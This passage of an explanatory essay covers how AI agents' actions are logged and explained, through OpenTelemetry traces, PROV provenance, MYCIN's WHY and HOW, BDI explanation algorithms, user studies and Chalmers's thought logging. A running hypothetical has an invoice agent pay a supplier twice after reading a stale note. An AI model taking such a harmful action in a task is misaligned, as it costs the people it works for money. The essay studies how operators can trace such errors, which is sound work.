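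A trace is a tree of spans. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and the spans below it cover each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what each span should contain. A span must name the operation and, for a model call, the provider. The conventions recommend adding the model's exact version, its settings, the reason it stopped writing, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it read and wrote. Instructions, messages, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are optional. For reasons of privacy, regulation and storage cost, software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user asks for them. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

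In one of the traces in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests a weather tool, the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and a second model call turns this into a sentence. By default, the trace leaves out this content. It shows that the first call had 47 input tokens and 17 output tokens, that it stopped to call a tool named *get_weather*, and that the second call had 97 input tokens and 52 output tokens. It doesn't show the city, the weather or the answer. For the invoice agent, a default trace shows how many times the payment tool ran and when, but not which invoice it paid.

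Spans also have no equivalent of *used*. The tree shows which operation ran inside which, and in the Paris example the tool call and the two model calls are probably siblings. An identifier for the tool call appears both in the tool's span and in the messages of the second model call, so a program can match them. But the messages are part of the optional content, so with the default settings an operator can infer that the second call read the tool's result only from the order of events.

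These conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, noted that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Some field names have already changed. For example, *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields, shows that *gen_ai.system* has become *gen_ai.provider.name*. Older software may keep using the old name, and a query for one name will miss records that use the other.

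### Which fields describe reasons

Nearly all the fields in PROV, PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry describe events that software outside the model can observe, such as a tool running or a prompt containing a certain email.

| What an operator wants to know | PROV | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry | Event or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | An entity that the call *used* | *Prompt* | Input messages and instructions, optional | Event |
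| What did it return? | An entity *generated by* the call | *ResponseData* | Output messages, optional | Event |
| What did the tool do? | An activity | *AgentTool*, with inputs and outputs | Tool span, with arguments and result optional | Event |
| Which call led to the action? | *wasInformedBy* | *wasInformedBy* | Order, nesting and tool call identifier | Event |
| What was the agent supposed to do? | A plan, if someone supplies one | The same, inherited from PROV | Instructions, optional | Intended steps |
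| Why did it act? | No specific field | The text of the response | A message part labelled "reasoning", optional | Reason, as the model states it |

Some field names are misleading. OpenTelemetry's "finish reason" records why the model stopped generating text, for example because the response was complete or a tool call was needed. The "evaluation explanation" is an evaluator's explanation of the score it gave a response, not of the agent's action.

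PROV's plan comes closer to an intention in Bratman's sense. W3C defines a plan as a set of actions or steps that agents intend to carry out to achieve some goals, and suggests recording plans to help explain what happened. But it sets no rules for what a plan contains or how to find out whether an agent has one. If the accounts department attaches "pay each invoice once" as a plan, the record shows what the department wanted, but the model may have been doing something else.

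OpenTelemetry's "reasoning" part is the only field in the table made specifically for a model's reasons. It holds the reasoning text that the provider returns with an answer. PROV-AGENT has no such field, so any reasoning has to be found in the response as a whole. One of its example queries is for "the reasoning behind the decision" at layer 2, and it returns the scores, the simulation results and whatever GPT-4o wrote. In both cases, the record proves only that an event occurred in which the model produced certain words. Separate tests are needed to determine whether those words report the actual causes of the decision.

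### Records of people's decisions

An agent's behaviour also depends on choices people made before it ran. A designer at the company may have approved a payment tool with no check for duplicates, and a trace of the run would not contain that decision.

In *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit*, Naja, Markovic and colleagues extend PROV to support accountability across a system's design, implementation, deployment and operation. They argue that an organisation should plan its records for each stage in advance. An accountability plan lists the steps that should be recorded, such as writing a specification for the training data or approving a model. An accountability trace then records who carried out each step and what they produced. So far, Naja and colleagues have worked out the detailed vocabulary only for the design stage.

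Because the plan specifies what should exist, a program can look for what is missing. In their example, a model's specification must mention at least one limitation, and the program reports an error if it doesn't. An ordinary Semantic Web reasoner would not report this omission, just as it would not flag the missing times in the BDI examples. The same technique could require every payment to have a recorded check for duplicates.

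Naja and colleagues tried the framework on an imaginary design process for a system that classifies medical images. The trace contained an activity for each of the plan's 19 steps and 48 pieces of information, including the 16 responsible people or organisations. A typical query retrieves the people or organisations that took part in each design step and what each of them produced. In one case, comparing intended uses showed that the classifier was meant for production but its training dataset was unsuitable for production systems. The trace also identified the people who chose and approved the dataset.

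They checked the graph with an automated reasoner and confirmed by hand that its inferences were correct. The one inconsistency came from another group's ontology that they had imported. These checks test the vocabulary's logic and provide little evidence of how the framework would work in a company. People typed in every entry through web forms, nobody measured how long that took, and developers of real systems had yet to try the framework. Some entries are hard to verify. For example, a user might have to state on a form whether a step was free of conflicts of interest, and the record would contain whatever they answered. Still, people can state their reasons when they approve a design, and an auditor can question them later.

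### Episodic memories in KnowRob

Recording what a robot did is harder because much of what matters during a task is physical. KnowRob, a knowledge system for robots that Moritz Tenorth and Michael Beetz introduced in 2009, can store episodic memories with two linked parts. One part contains timestamped data from the robot's sensors and joints, such as camera images and the position of each limb. The other part, called the narrative, describes the same period in symbols: the task, its subtasks, the objects involved and when each action began and ended.

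Times link the narrative to the sensor data. Suppose a robot drops a cup while setting a table, and an engineer asks where its gripper was when it began to grasp the cup. The system finds the grasping action in the narrative, reads its start time and looks up the gripper's position at that moment. The system needs both parts because the sensor data doesn't label anything as a grasp and the narrative doesn't contain every position.

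The narrative can also come closer than an agent trace to giving the reason for an action. If the robot's control program works through explicit tasks and subtasks and writes the narrative as it runs, the entry "grasp the cup, as part of setting the table" describes the structure that produced the movement. Such a narrative is faithful for the same reason as the beliefs in SEMAS, but labels that someone adds to a video afterwards may not be.

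### Input that was available and input that was used

For a language model, the record usually covers the inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. A reader can use it to prove that the stale note about invoice 4471 was in the prompt, but not that the model relied on the note when it decided to pay.

W3C described this general problem long before language model agents existed. In its example, an artist mixes some paint while working on a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, yet the picture does not derive from that paint. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the earlier entity must also have influenced the later one. PROV does not specify how to establish that influence, so in terms of the four parts of a semantic framework, *wasDerivedFrom* has a definition but no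 rule of application.

A rule for *prompt7 – wasDerivedFrom – memoryNote* is easy to supply, because ordinary code copied the note into the prompt and an inspector can read that code. There is no such code for *response7 – wasDerivedFrom – memoryNote*. If the logging software automatically adds a statement like this for everything in the prompt, it records possible influences as actual ones.

A sample trace in OpenTelemetry's documentation illustrates how an agent can run a tool and then give an answer that doesn't draw on its output. A model runs a short program that picks a random number and squares it. The program's recorded output is "(10, 20)", but the model's answer gives the number as 89 and its square as 7921. The figures are presumably unchecked placeholders, since 20 isn't the square of 10 either. But a real trace could contain the same mismatch, and a graph that linked the answer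 to the tool's output would wrongly suggest that the answer came from it.

Provenance is more reliable for ruling influences out. By W3C's definition, an entity could not have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. So if the record is complete and the note was never in any prompt, the operator can rule out that the agent read the note and was misled. The record has to include indirect routes, because the agent might have read a summary of the note instead. Similarly, if a complete record contains no search for an earlier payment, the operator knows that the agent didn't search for one. But in the example above, the note and the supplier's email were both in the prompt and the agent made no such search, so all three explanations for the second payment remain possible.

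To find out whether the note mattered, the operator can run the model call again without it. If $P$ is the original prompt and $P_{-d}$ is the same prompt without document $d$, the effect of the document is

$$\Delta_d = \Pr(\text{pay} \mid P) - \Pr(\text{pay} \mid P_{-d})$$

Each probability has to come from repeated runs, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. For example, if the model pays in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. This test requires the full prompt, the model's version and its settings. A default OpenTelemetry trace lacks the prompt, so the operator would have to turn on content capture before anything goes wrong.

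Even a careful test can miss an influence. Suppose the note and the supplier's email both describe the invoice as unpaid. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other is enough to make the model pay. If the payments stop only when both are removed, the operator learns that the two documents matter together, but not which of them the model relied on when it paid.

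## Answering why-questions from explicit reasoning

An operator can get a more direct answer from a program that reasons with explicit rules, because the program can record which rule it applied and which facts satisfied it. Nobody has to remove documents one by one to find out what mattered. An influential early example was a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

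MYCIN, a Stanford University program, helped physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose which drugs to prescribe. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules. One rule is that if an organism is round and gives a negative result on a Gram stain, a common laboratory test, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.8, where 1 means definite.

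MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, then tried to establish their conditions by applying more rules or asking the physician. As it did so, it built a "history tree" that linked each goal to its subgoals and recorded which questions MYCIN had asked, which rules it had tried, and why any had failed.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how physicians could explore this tree. The command WHY moved up from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to its grounds. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN answered that it was trying to determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and displayed the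 rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY brought up the next goal, identifying the organism.

The physician then used HOW to ask about two of the established facts. MYCIN cited Rule 27 for the organism's need for oxygen. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN's answers to why-questions were faithful because it took them from the rules it was running. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, the feature began as a debugging aid, a command Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule as program code. The group realised that an English translation would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a physician, and Randall Davis later developed the command into WHY and HOW. When the group surveyed 200 physicians some years later, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program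 of this kind.

MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion, by reporting what had stopped the relevant rules from applying. This would help the operator of the invoice agent, who wants to know why it never looked for an earlier payment. If the agent were rule-based, the answer might be that its rule for finding duplicates applies only to invoices above £1,000.

MYCIN always interpreted WHY as "Why do you want this information?" The project members found that some simple questions could have four or five meanings, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. MYCIN didn't keep track of the conversation, so it couldn't determine which one the user meant.

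### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the project, found a deeper problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, examines why the rules were so hard to teach. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this explanation, so it could display the rule but not justify it. The rule had puzzled Clancey for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why it was so difficult to understand.

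MYCIN could give good advice without storing the reason for its rule against giving children tetracycline, because the drug stains teeth through the same steps in every child. But the reason matters in unusual cases. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a physician who knows that the danger is stained teeth can decide to break the rule.

The conditions of a rule could also be misleading. One rule says that an alcoholic patient over 17 with bacterial meningitis may be infected with either of two organisms. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, and is not medical evidence. Three other conditions in the rule establish the context, and their order determines which question MYCIN addresses first. MYCIN stored all of these in the same form as the medical evidence, so it could not tell a user what purpose each condition served.

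The order in which MYCIN tried its rules had little to do with medicine. It went through the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN had considered alcoholism before steroids, the answer would be that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. That answer is faithful to how the program worked, but it wouldn't help someone learning to diagnose meningitis.

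Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three categories. *Support* is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. *Structure* is how medical concepts are grouped, for example into common and unusual causes of a disease. *Strategy* is the plan for deciding which possibilities to consider and when.

Justifying a rule is difficult because a causal explanation can always go into more detail. An explanation of why tetracycline blackens teeth soon gets into the chemistry of how it binds to bone. Clancey argued that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as that nobody wants black teeth. He tested this idea with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and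 causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

Developers can't always get the justification for a rule from the expert who supplied it. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling steps they had consciously taken.

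### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, that made strategy explicit. MYCIN already allowed "meta-rules", rules about the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule had MYCIN try rules mentioning a certain family of gut bacteria before rules mentioning another group. The meta-rule didn't include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first.

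NEOMYCIN's meta-rules state such principles without mentioning any particular disease. Under one rule, the program considers common causes, and under the next, it pursues unusual causes if there are any. A separate part of the system labels the causes of each disease as common or unusual. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN uses the label "unusual causes" to find three groups of bacteria, including *Listeria*, and considers each in turn. It can therefore explain why it asks about *Listeria* by giving both the general strategy and the medical fact that *Listeria* is an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis.

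Some of the strategy was still implicit. For example, the order of certain meta-rules was arbitrary, because the developers had no theory of which should come first. The medical justifications were still missing, as they were from every system that Clancey compared. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out what their own rules were for.

William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) dealt with the missing justifications by changing how developers produced the program. Swartout used it to create an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in large doses. The developer gave XPLAIN facts about causes, such as that low potassium and digitalis can both make the heart beat abnormally. The developer also supplied general principles, such as reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that adds to its dangerous effects. XPLAIN combined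 these facts and principles to write the adviser's code and recorded how it derived each part. If a user asked why the adviser requested the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use this record to trace the request back to the principle and facts behind it.

In XPLAIN, the justification helped to produce the code and was not just a comment added afterwards. It could still be medically wrong if the developer had supplied a false fact. In the 1970s, the MYCIN group thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, Clancey regarded them as after-the-fact accounts of a design, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

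### Explaining a BDI agent's action

A BDI agent acts on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which provide much of the material needed to explain its actions. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, a summary of their 2021 article, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues present an algorithm that uses this material to answer questions of the form "Why did you do X?" They based it on work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain deliberate actions by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings". Valuings are positive or negative attitudes towards something, such as liking snow, and the algorithm represents them as preferences between options.

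In one example, an academic named Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. Jo's goals form a tree with "get coffee" at the top and three options below it.

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | Free | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free | Go to the office, take a coffee pod, get coffee |
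| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Jo cares most about quality, then about money, then about distance. Suppose that Ann is out, but a staff card is available and Jo has money. Jo goes to the shop, and someone asks, "Why did you pay at the shop?" The algorithm builds the answer as follows:

1. It checks the record of what Jo did. If Jo never paid, the question makes no sense and the algorithm stops.
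2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. Jo had money.
3. It goes up the tree to find the goals that the action served. Paying was part of getting coffee from the shop. The algorithm leaves out the top goal, "get coffee", because the more specific goal already implies it.
4. Wherever Jo had to choose between options, it gives the condition that made the chosen option available, the reasons why other options were unavailable, and a preference for the chosen option over any that remained.
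5. It looks for later steps that depended on the action. Jo had to pay before getting the coffee.
6. It adds any option that Jo tried without success. Here there is none, but if Jo had gone to Ann's office first and found it empty, the answer would mention the failed attempt.

In ordinary English, the resulting explanation is:

> I had money. Ann was not in her office. I preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's because it is better, and quality matters most to me. I needed to pay to get the coffee, and I wanted to get coffee from the shop.

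The treatment of rejected options in step 4 can be stated exactly. If the options are $N_1, \dots, N_n$ with conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and the agent chose $N_x$, the algorithm adds two sets of reasons:

$$B = \{\neg c_i : i \neq x \text{ and } c_i \text{ was false}\}$$

$$V = \{N_i < N_x : i \neq x \text{ and } c_i \text{ was true}\}$$

Here $N_i < N_x$ means that the agent preferred $N_x$ to $N_i$. In the example, $B$ contains the fact that Ann was not in her office, and $V$ contains the preference for the shop over the kitchen.

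The algorithm infers the preferences in $V$ from the agent's choices. Because Jo chose the shop when the kitchen was available, it infers that Jo preferred the shop. This is correct if the agent compares its options. But if the agent takes the first available plan on a list, the true reason for the choice is the order of the list, as it was in MYCIN, and the explanation reports a preference that the agent doesn't have. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a later version of the algorithm that has a separate label for choices from an ordered list. For these, it reports only why the earlier options were unavailable. The explanation is therefore faithful only if the designer has labelled the choice correctly.

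These explanations also get long. Suppose Jo went to the kitchen instead and used a personal staff card. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts: Jo wanted kitchen coffee, had a card, knew a staff card was available, knew Ann was out, preferred using that card to borrowing one, and preferred the kitchen to the shop.

Winikoff's newer algorithm can answer the narrower question "Why did you get your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?" It leaves out the goals that both actions would have served and keeps the point where the agent chose between them. It also leaves out what made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that the person asking found nothing strange in those actions. The two remaining reasons are that Jo had a card and preferred to use it. Winikoff compared both kinds of answer on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that the contrastive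 ones were significantly shorter. *Ex-Plan*, a method by Davies and Esfandiari, answers similar questions for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents.

The invoice agent's operator might ask, "Why did you pay 4471 instead of marking it as settled?" A BDI version of the agent could answer, "I believed it was unpaid." That would narrow the search considerably, but the operator would still have to find out where the belief came from. Winikoff's algorithm stops at the belief, whereas MYCIN's HOW command could trace a belief back to a rule or to something the physician had said.

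*Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue in which a person and an agent compare their accounts of the beliefs, plans and outside events that led to an action. They share these accounts bit by bit until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. If the operator's account included the bank's confirmation of the first payment and the agent's did not, the dialogue would bring out this difference, and the operator could then look for the missing message.

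### Which explanations people prefer

A full list of reasons may contain more than anyone wants to read, so researchers have asked people which parts they find most useful. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report three small studies of characters in training simulations. The characters' goals and beliefs formed trees like Jo's. Participants chose between or rated explanations that each contained a single goal, belief or next step.

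In one study, eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors played through a scenario about a fire aboard a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. The researchers could classify every reason as a belief or a goal. When the instructors then chose from prepared explanations, they mostly preferred those that gave goals.

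Another study used 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting. They read about a house fire and picked the most useful explanation for each of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. Their choices depended on how the action fitted into the tree:

| Type of action | Goal directly above | Goal two levels above | Belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several actions, all of them necessary | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
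| One option out of several | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| An action needed only in certain conditions | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

These results make sense because a firefighter choosing among several options has the same goal for all of them, so only a belief about the situation explains the choice.

In the third study, 30 people who could make pancakes rated explanations of a simulated cook's actions from 1 to 5. Each participant saw only one type of explanation. Explanations that gave goals scored higher than those that gave beliefs for every type of action, but the highest average for any combination of explanation type and action type was only 3.4. Harbers and colleagues describe the top scores as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so even the best explanations scored only slightly above the midpoint.

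Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices preferred beliefs as explanations because beliefs are harder to guess from the context, while experts think more about the overall purpose. This is plausible, but the studies differed in tasks and methods, so expertise may not be the cause of the difference.

None of these explanations included preferences between options. Winikoff and colleagues tested explanations with preferences in two surveys. The first recruited 109 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each participant read one version of the coffee story and ranked five explanations. The two highest-ranked explanations both included preferences. One combined a general preference with a belief, for example that this was the best coffee available and that Jo had no money. The other gave only a specific comparison, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's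 and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three versions, people liked the combined explanation more than the comparison alone.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) detail the second survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. It recruited participants mainly through universities and social media. They imagined that SAM, an assistant on their phone, had bought them a bus ticket home although they usually walked or cycled. They then ranked five explanations made from beliefs, desires, preferences and "links", which are statements that one action was necessary for another. The explanation with only beliefs and preferences ranked first. Including preferences in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would favour it by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including links reduced the odds by 69 per cent.

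The figure for links is hard to interpret because the only explanation with links was also the longest. The survey didn't include an explanation with beliefs, desires and preferences but no links, so it can't show directly whether people would like that combination best. Still, the most popular explanation was longer than two of the others, which is some evidence against Harbers and colleagues' practice of limiting explanations to one reason.

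People can prefer an explanation without understanding the agent. The participants in these studies judged how useful, natural or convincing an explanation seemed, but nobody asked them to predict what the agent would do next or to find a fault in it. Winikoff and Sidorenko measured comprehensibility by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I understand this explanation". People can agree with that statement and still be wrong about the agent if the explanation is false. In Clancey's example from medicine, students learned that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it was still a good way to remember the symptom.

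Winikoff's 2026 study compared answers with and without a contrast, and explanations with no explanation. It found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, and that these answers increased trust, *perceived* understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Showing whether explanations help people supervise an agent would require experiments on operators' performance.

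### Hybrids of explicit and learned reasoning

Modern agents rely on machine learning for abilities that are hard to write as rules, such as recognising objects in a picture. Some researchers combine it with explicit reasoning and explain only that reasoning. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues describe agents that make decisions using hand-built knowledge and leave perception and movement to learned components. They use large language models only for tasks that need no explanation, or where mistakes would not make the agent unreliable.

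In a demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he has lost in his apartment. The ground vehicle translates his request into a formal language whose terms have fixed meanings. It then looks up its plan for finding lost objects, which requires information about what the object is, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. His request specifies only that the object is his keys, so the vehicle asks him for the rest.

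On-screen panels show the robots' interpretation of the request, their current tasks and their "thoughts", which are English versions of their reasoning in the formal language. An operator who wonders why the ground vehicle asked what the keys looked like can read that this was a precondition of its plan. This resembles MYCIN's answer to WHY, except that the operator doesn't have to ask to see the reasoning.

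The panels do not show how the robots move or how they search each part of the apartment. The explicit part of the system decides when to search and stores which zones exist, but a separate robotic layer controls the search. If the drone flew over the keys and failed to recognise them, the operator could see that it had searched the zone and found nothing, but not why it had missed them. The panels also do not show how the robots choose their words. For example, when describing the same location, the ground vehicle uses compass directions with the drone but says "behind the couch" to Danny, who finds that easier than "north of the couch".

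Nirenburg and colleagues argue that nobody needs to know exactly how a robot extends its arm. That may be true while the arm works, but an engineer would want to know after an accident. They also predict that generative AI will always be unexplainable, but a demonstration with two simulated robots can't establish that.

In *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (June 2026), the independent researcher Anantharangachar describes a system that turns a mathematical or scientific problem into a graph of explicit steps that a program can carry out. The system first assigns the problem to a family of theorems and selects an ontology for the subject. It then identifies the objects in the problem, describes their initial state, and chooses operators, which are procedures that change one state into another. Each operator has a "contract" that specifies what must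 be true before and after it runs.

Suppose a problem gives the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle as 3 and 4 and asks for the longest. The system could select Pythagoras's theorem and record the two lengths and the right angle as the initial state. One operator would square the lengths and add the results to get 25, and another would take the square root to get 5. The first operator's contract would require a right angle. Anyone who doubted the answer could rerun the graph and inspect the state after each step.

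Anantharangachar tested the system on problems from mathematical benchmarks and on hand-picked cases. The system assigned theorems and built ontologies well, but it had more trouble creating the states its operators needed and satisfying the conditions that had to hold during a run. Anantharangachar identifies these two difficulties as the main obstacles to solving problems from start to finish.

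The graph shows what happened after the system chose a theorem, but not why it chose that theorem, because that choice is learned. If the system wrongly recorded a right angle in a triangle that has none, every contract could still be satisfied, and running the graph again would give the same wrong answer. The operator would have to compare the initial state with the original problem to find the mistake. The graph describes only the system's explicit steps, so it would not reveal how a language model had reached an answer to the same problem.

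## Logging the beliefs and goals of a neural network

A neural network has no list of rules or goals to consult, so researchers have to infer what it believes and wants from its activations and behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme for doing this. Propositional interpretability explains a system by its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending, each directed at something that can be true or false. Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought logging system, which would take in the facts about a network's computation, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. In January 2025 he knew of no broad and reliable technique for this, and he expected the work to take decades.

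### Why a list of active concepts is not enough

Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activation that appears when a network processes text about a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A log of these patterns would show which concepts were active at each moment, but the same concepts can form opposite propositions. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, and the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

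Suppose that the concepts *invoice 4471*, *paid* and *not* are all active just before the invoice agent pays the invoice a second time. They could combine into "4471 has not been paid", or they could come from two separate beliefs, "4471 has been paid" and "the supplier has not replied". To tell which, the operator needs to know how the concepts are combined.

A log has to give the agent's attitude toward a proposition as well as the proposition itself. "The supplier receives two payments" might be a prediction, a goal, or a supposition that the agent is using to work out what could go wrong. Chalmers makes the same point about loans. An AI system's belief that members of some group are often denied loans is very different from having that as a goal.

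He also separates active attitudes from standing ones, much as Toyoshima and colleagues did for people. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights, the parameters learned in training. Anyone who reads only the activations from one run will miss most of what the network has learned.

### The form of an entry

Chalmers gives a very simple log for a system playing chess. It has four entries:

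| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. A judgement, in his usage, is a belief that is active at the time.

The philosopher David Lewis had suggested a fuller format fifty years earlier, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Each line of the solution records one of Karl's beliefs or desires, with its degree and time, and identifies its content by a sentence that would express it in a given context.

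| Part of an entry | Lewis | Chalmers's chess log | An entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose attitude it is | Karl's | The chess system's, unstated | The agent's, on this run |
| Kind of attitude | Belief or desire | Goal or judgement | Belief |
| Degree | Always given | Given for the judgement only | 0.9 |
| Time | Always given | Shown by the order of entries | 14:04 |
| Content | A sentence and its context | A sentence | "Invoice 4471 is unpaid", in this company's accounts |

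Lewis's extra details are useful. "It was paid yesterday" expresses a different proposition every day, so a log that leaves out the context may be impossible to interpret a week later. His degrees of desire need more care. Desire has no natural zero or unit, and he sets both arbitrarily, so a desire of strength 5 in one agent's log can't be compared with a 5 in another's.

Lewis hoped to analyse every other attitude as a pattern of beliefs and desires, whereas Chalmers allows separate log entries for attitudes such as intention and supposition. Chalmers's approach suits an operator better, given Bratman's reasons for distinguishing intentions from desires.

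It isn't obvious whose attitudes a language model's log should record. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates: the model itself, one instance of it processing a particular text, and the model while it plays a particular character. Because a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, they think it will sometimes be useful to assign beliefs to an instance. Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it.

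Chalmers suggests two additions to the basic log. Reason logging links an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in forming it. Mechanism logging identifies the internal processes responsible for it. With both, a log of the second payment might look like this:

| No. | Entry | Reasons | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: settle every unpaid invoice | None logged | Pattern A, layer 12 |
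| 2 | Belief (0.95): the first payment of 4471 failed | None logged | Pattern B, layer 15 |
| 3 | Belief (0.9): 4471 is unpaid | 2 | Pattern C, layer 20 |
| 4 | Goal: pay 4471 | 1 and 3 | Pattern D, layer 31 |
| 5 | Action: pay 4471 | 4 | Call to the payment tool |

An operator could follow the reasons back from the payment to the false belief in entry 2, and then look for the stale note that caused it. The links resemble *motivates* and *supports* in the BDI Ontology, but under Chalmers's condition each link is a causal claim. The link between entries 2 and 3 would be false if the agent held both beliefs but had formed belief 3 from the supplier's email rather than from belief 2.

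The mechanism column matters when two systems reach the same belief in different ways. One agent might compare each invoice with the ledger, while another treats every invoice as unpaid unless it receives an email confirming payment. Both agents' logs would contain the entry "4471 is unpaid". But the agents would behave differently if the ledger showed a payment for which there was no email, and the operator could not predict this from a log of attitudes alone.

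### Choosing what to log

No log can be complete. If the agent believes that 4471 is unpaid, it arguably also has a standing belief that 4471 is unpaid or Leeds is in France. The same is true of "4471 is unpaid or *q*" for any *q*, so a single belief brings infinitely many others with it. Chalmers considers several ways to shorten the list.

One option is to record only active attitudes. This removes the pointless beliefs about Leeds, but it also leaves out standing beliefs that should have become active and didn't. For example, the agent may have learned that this supplier often sends the same invoice twice. If that belief stayed inactive, its absence from the log might be the most important fact about the second payment, but the log would not show that anything was missing.

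Another approach is to rank attitudes by significance and log only the highest-ranked ones. Chalmers doesn't specify how to measure significance. An obvious measure would be how much the agent's behaviour would change if the attitude were different, but this requires a separate test for every candidate attitude, and someone has to choose the candidates first.

The log could also work by search. An operator would ask, "Did the agent believe that 4471 had been paid?" and the system would check for that belief alone. This avoids the infinite list, but it finds only what people think to ask about, so it can miss unexpected goals, which are among the main things an operator would want a log to reveal. A workable system would probably record active attitudes automatically and use searches for standing ones.

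### What makes an entry correct

A log entry is correct if the network has the belief or goal it records, and this depends on what gives an internal state its content. Philosophers have many theories of content, most of which Chalmers finds rely on information, use, or both.

For example, researchers might find a pattern V in the invoice agent's activations and interpret it in the log as the belief that an invoice is unpaid.

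According to information theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Certain neurons in the visual system, for instance, represent edges because they fire when edges are present. To apply this to V, the researchers would check when it appears. Suppose V is present for nearly all unpaid invoices and hardly any paid ones. That supports the log's interpretation, but in the training data the unpaid invoices were almost always the ones with no payment in the ledger, so V correlates just as well with "the ledger shows no payment".

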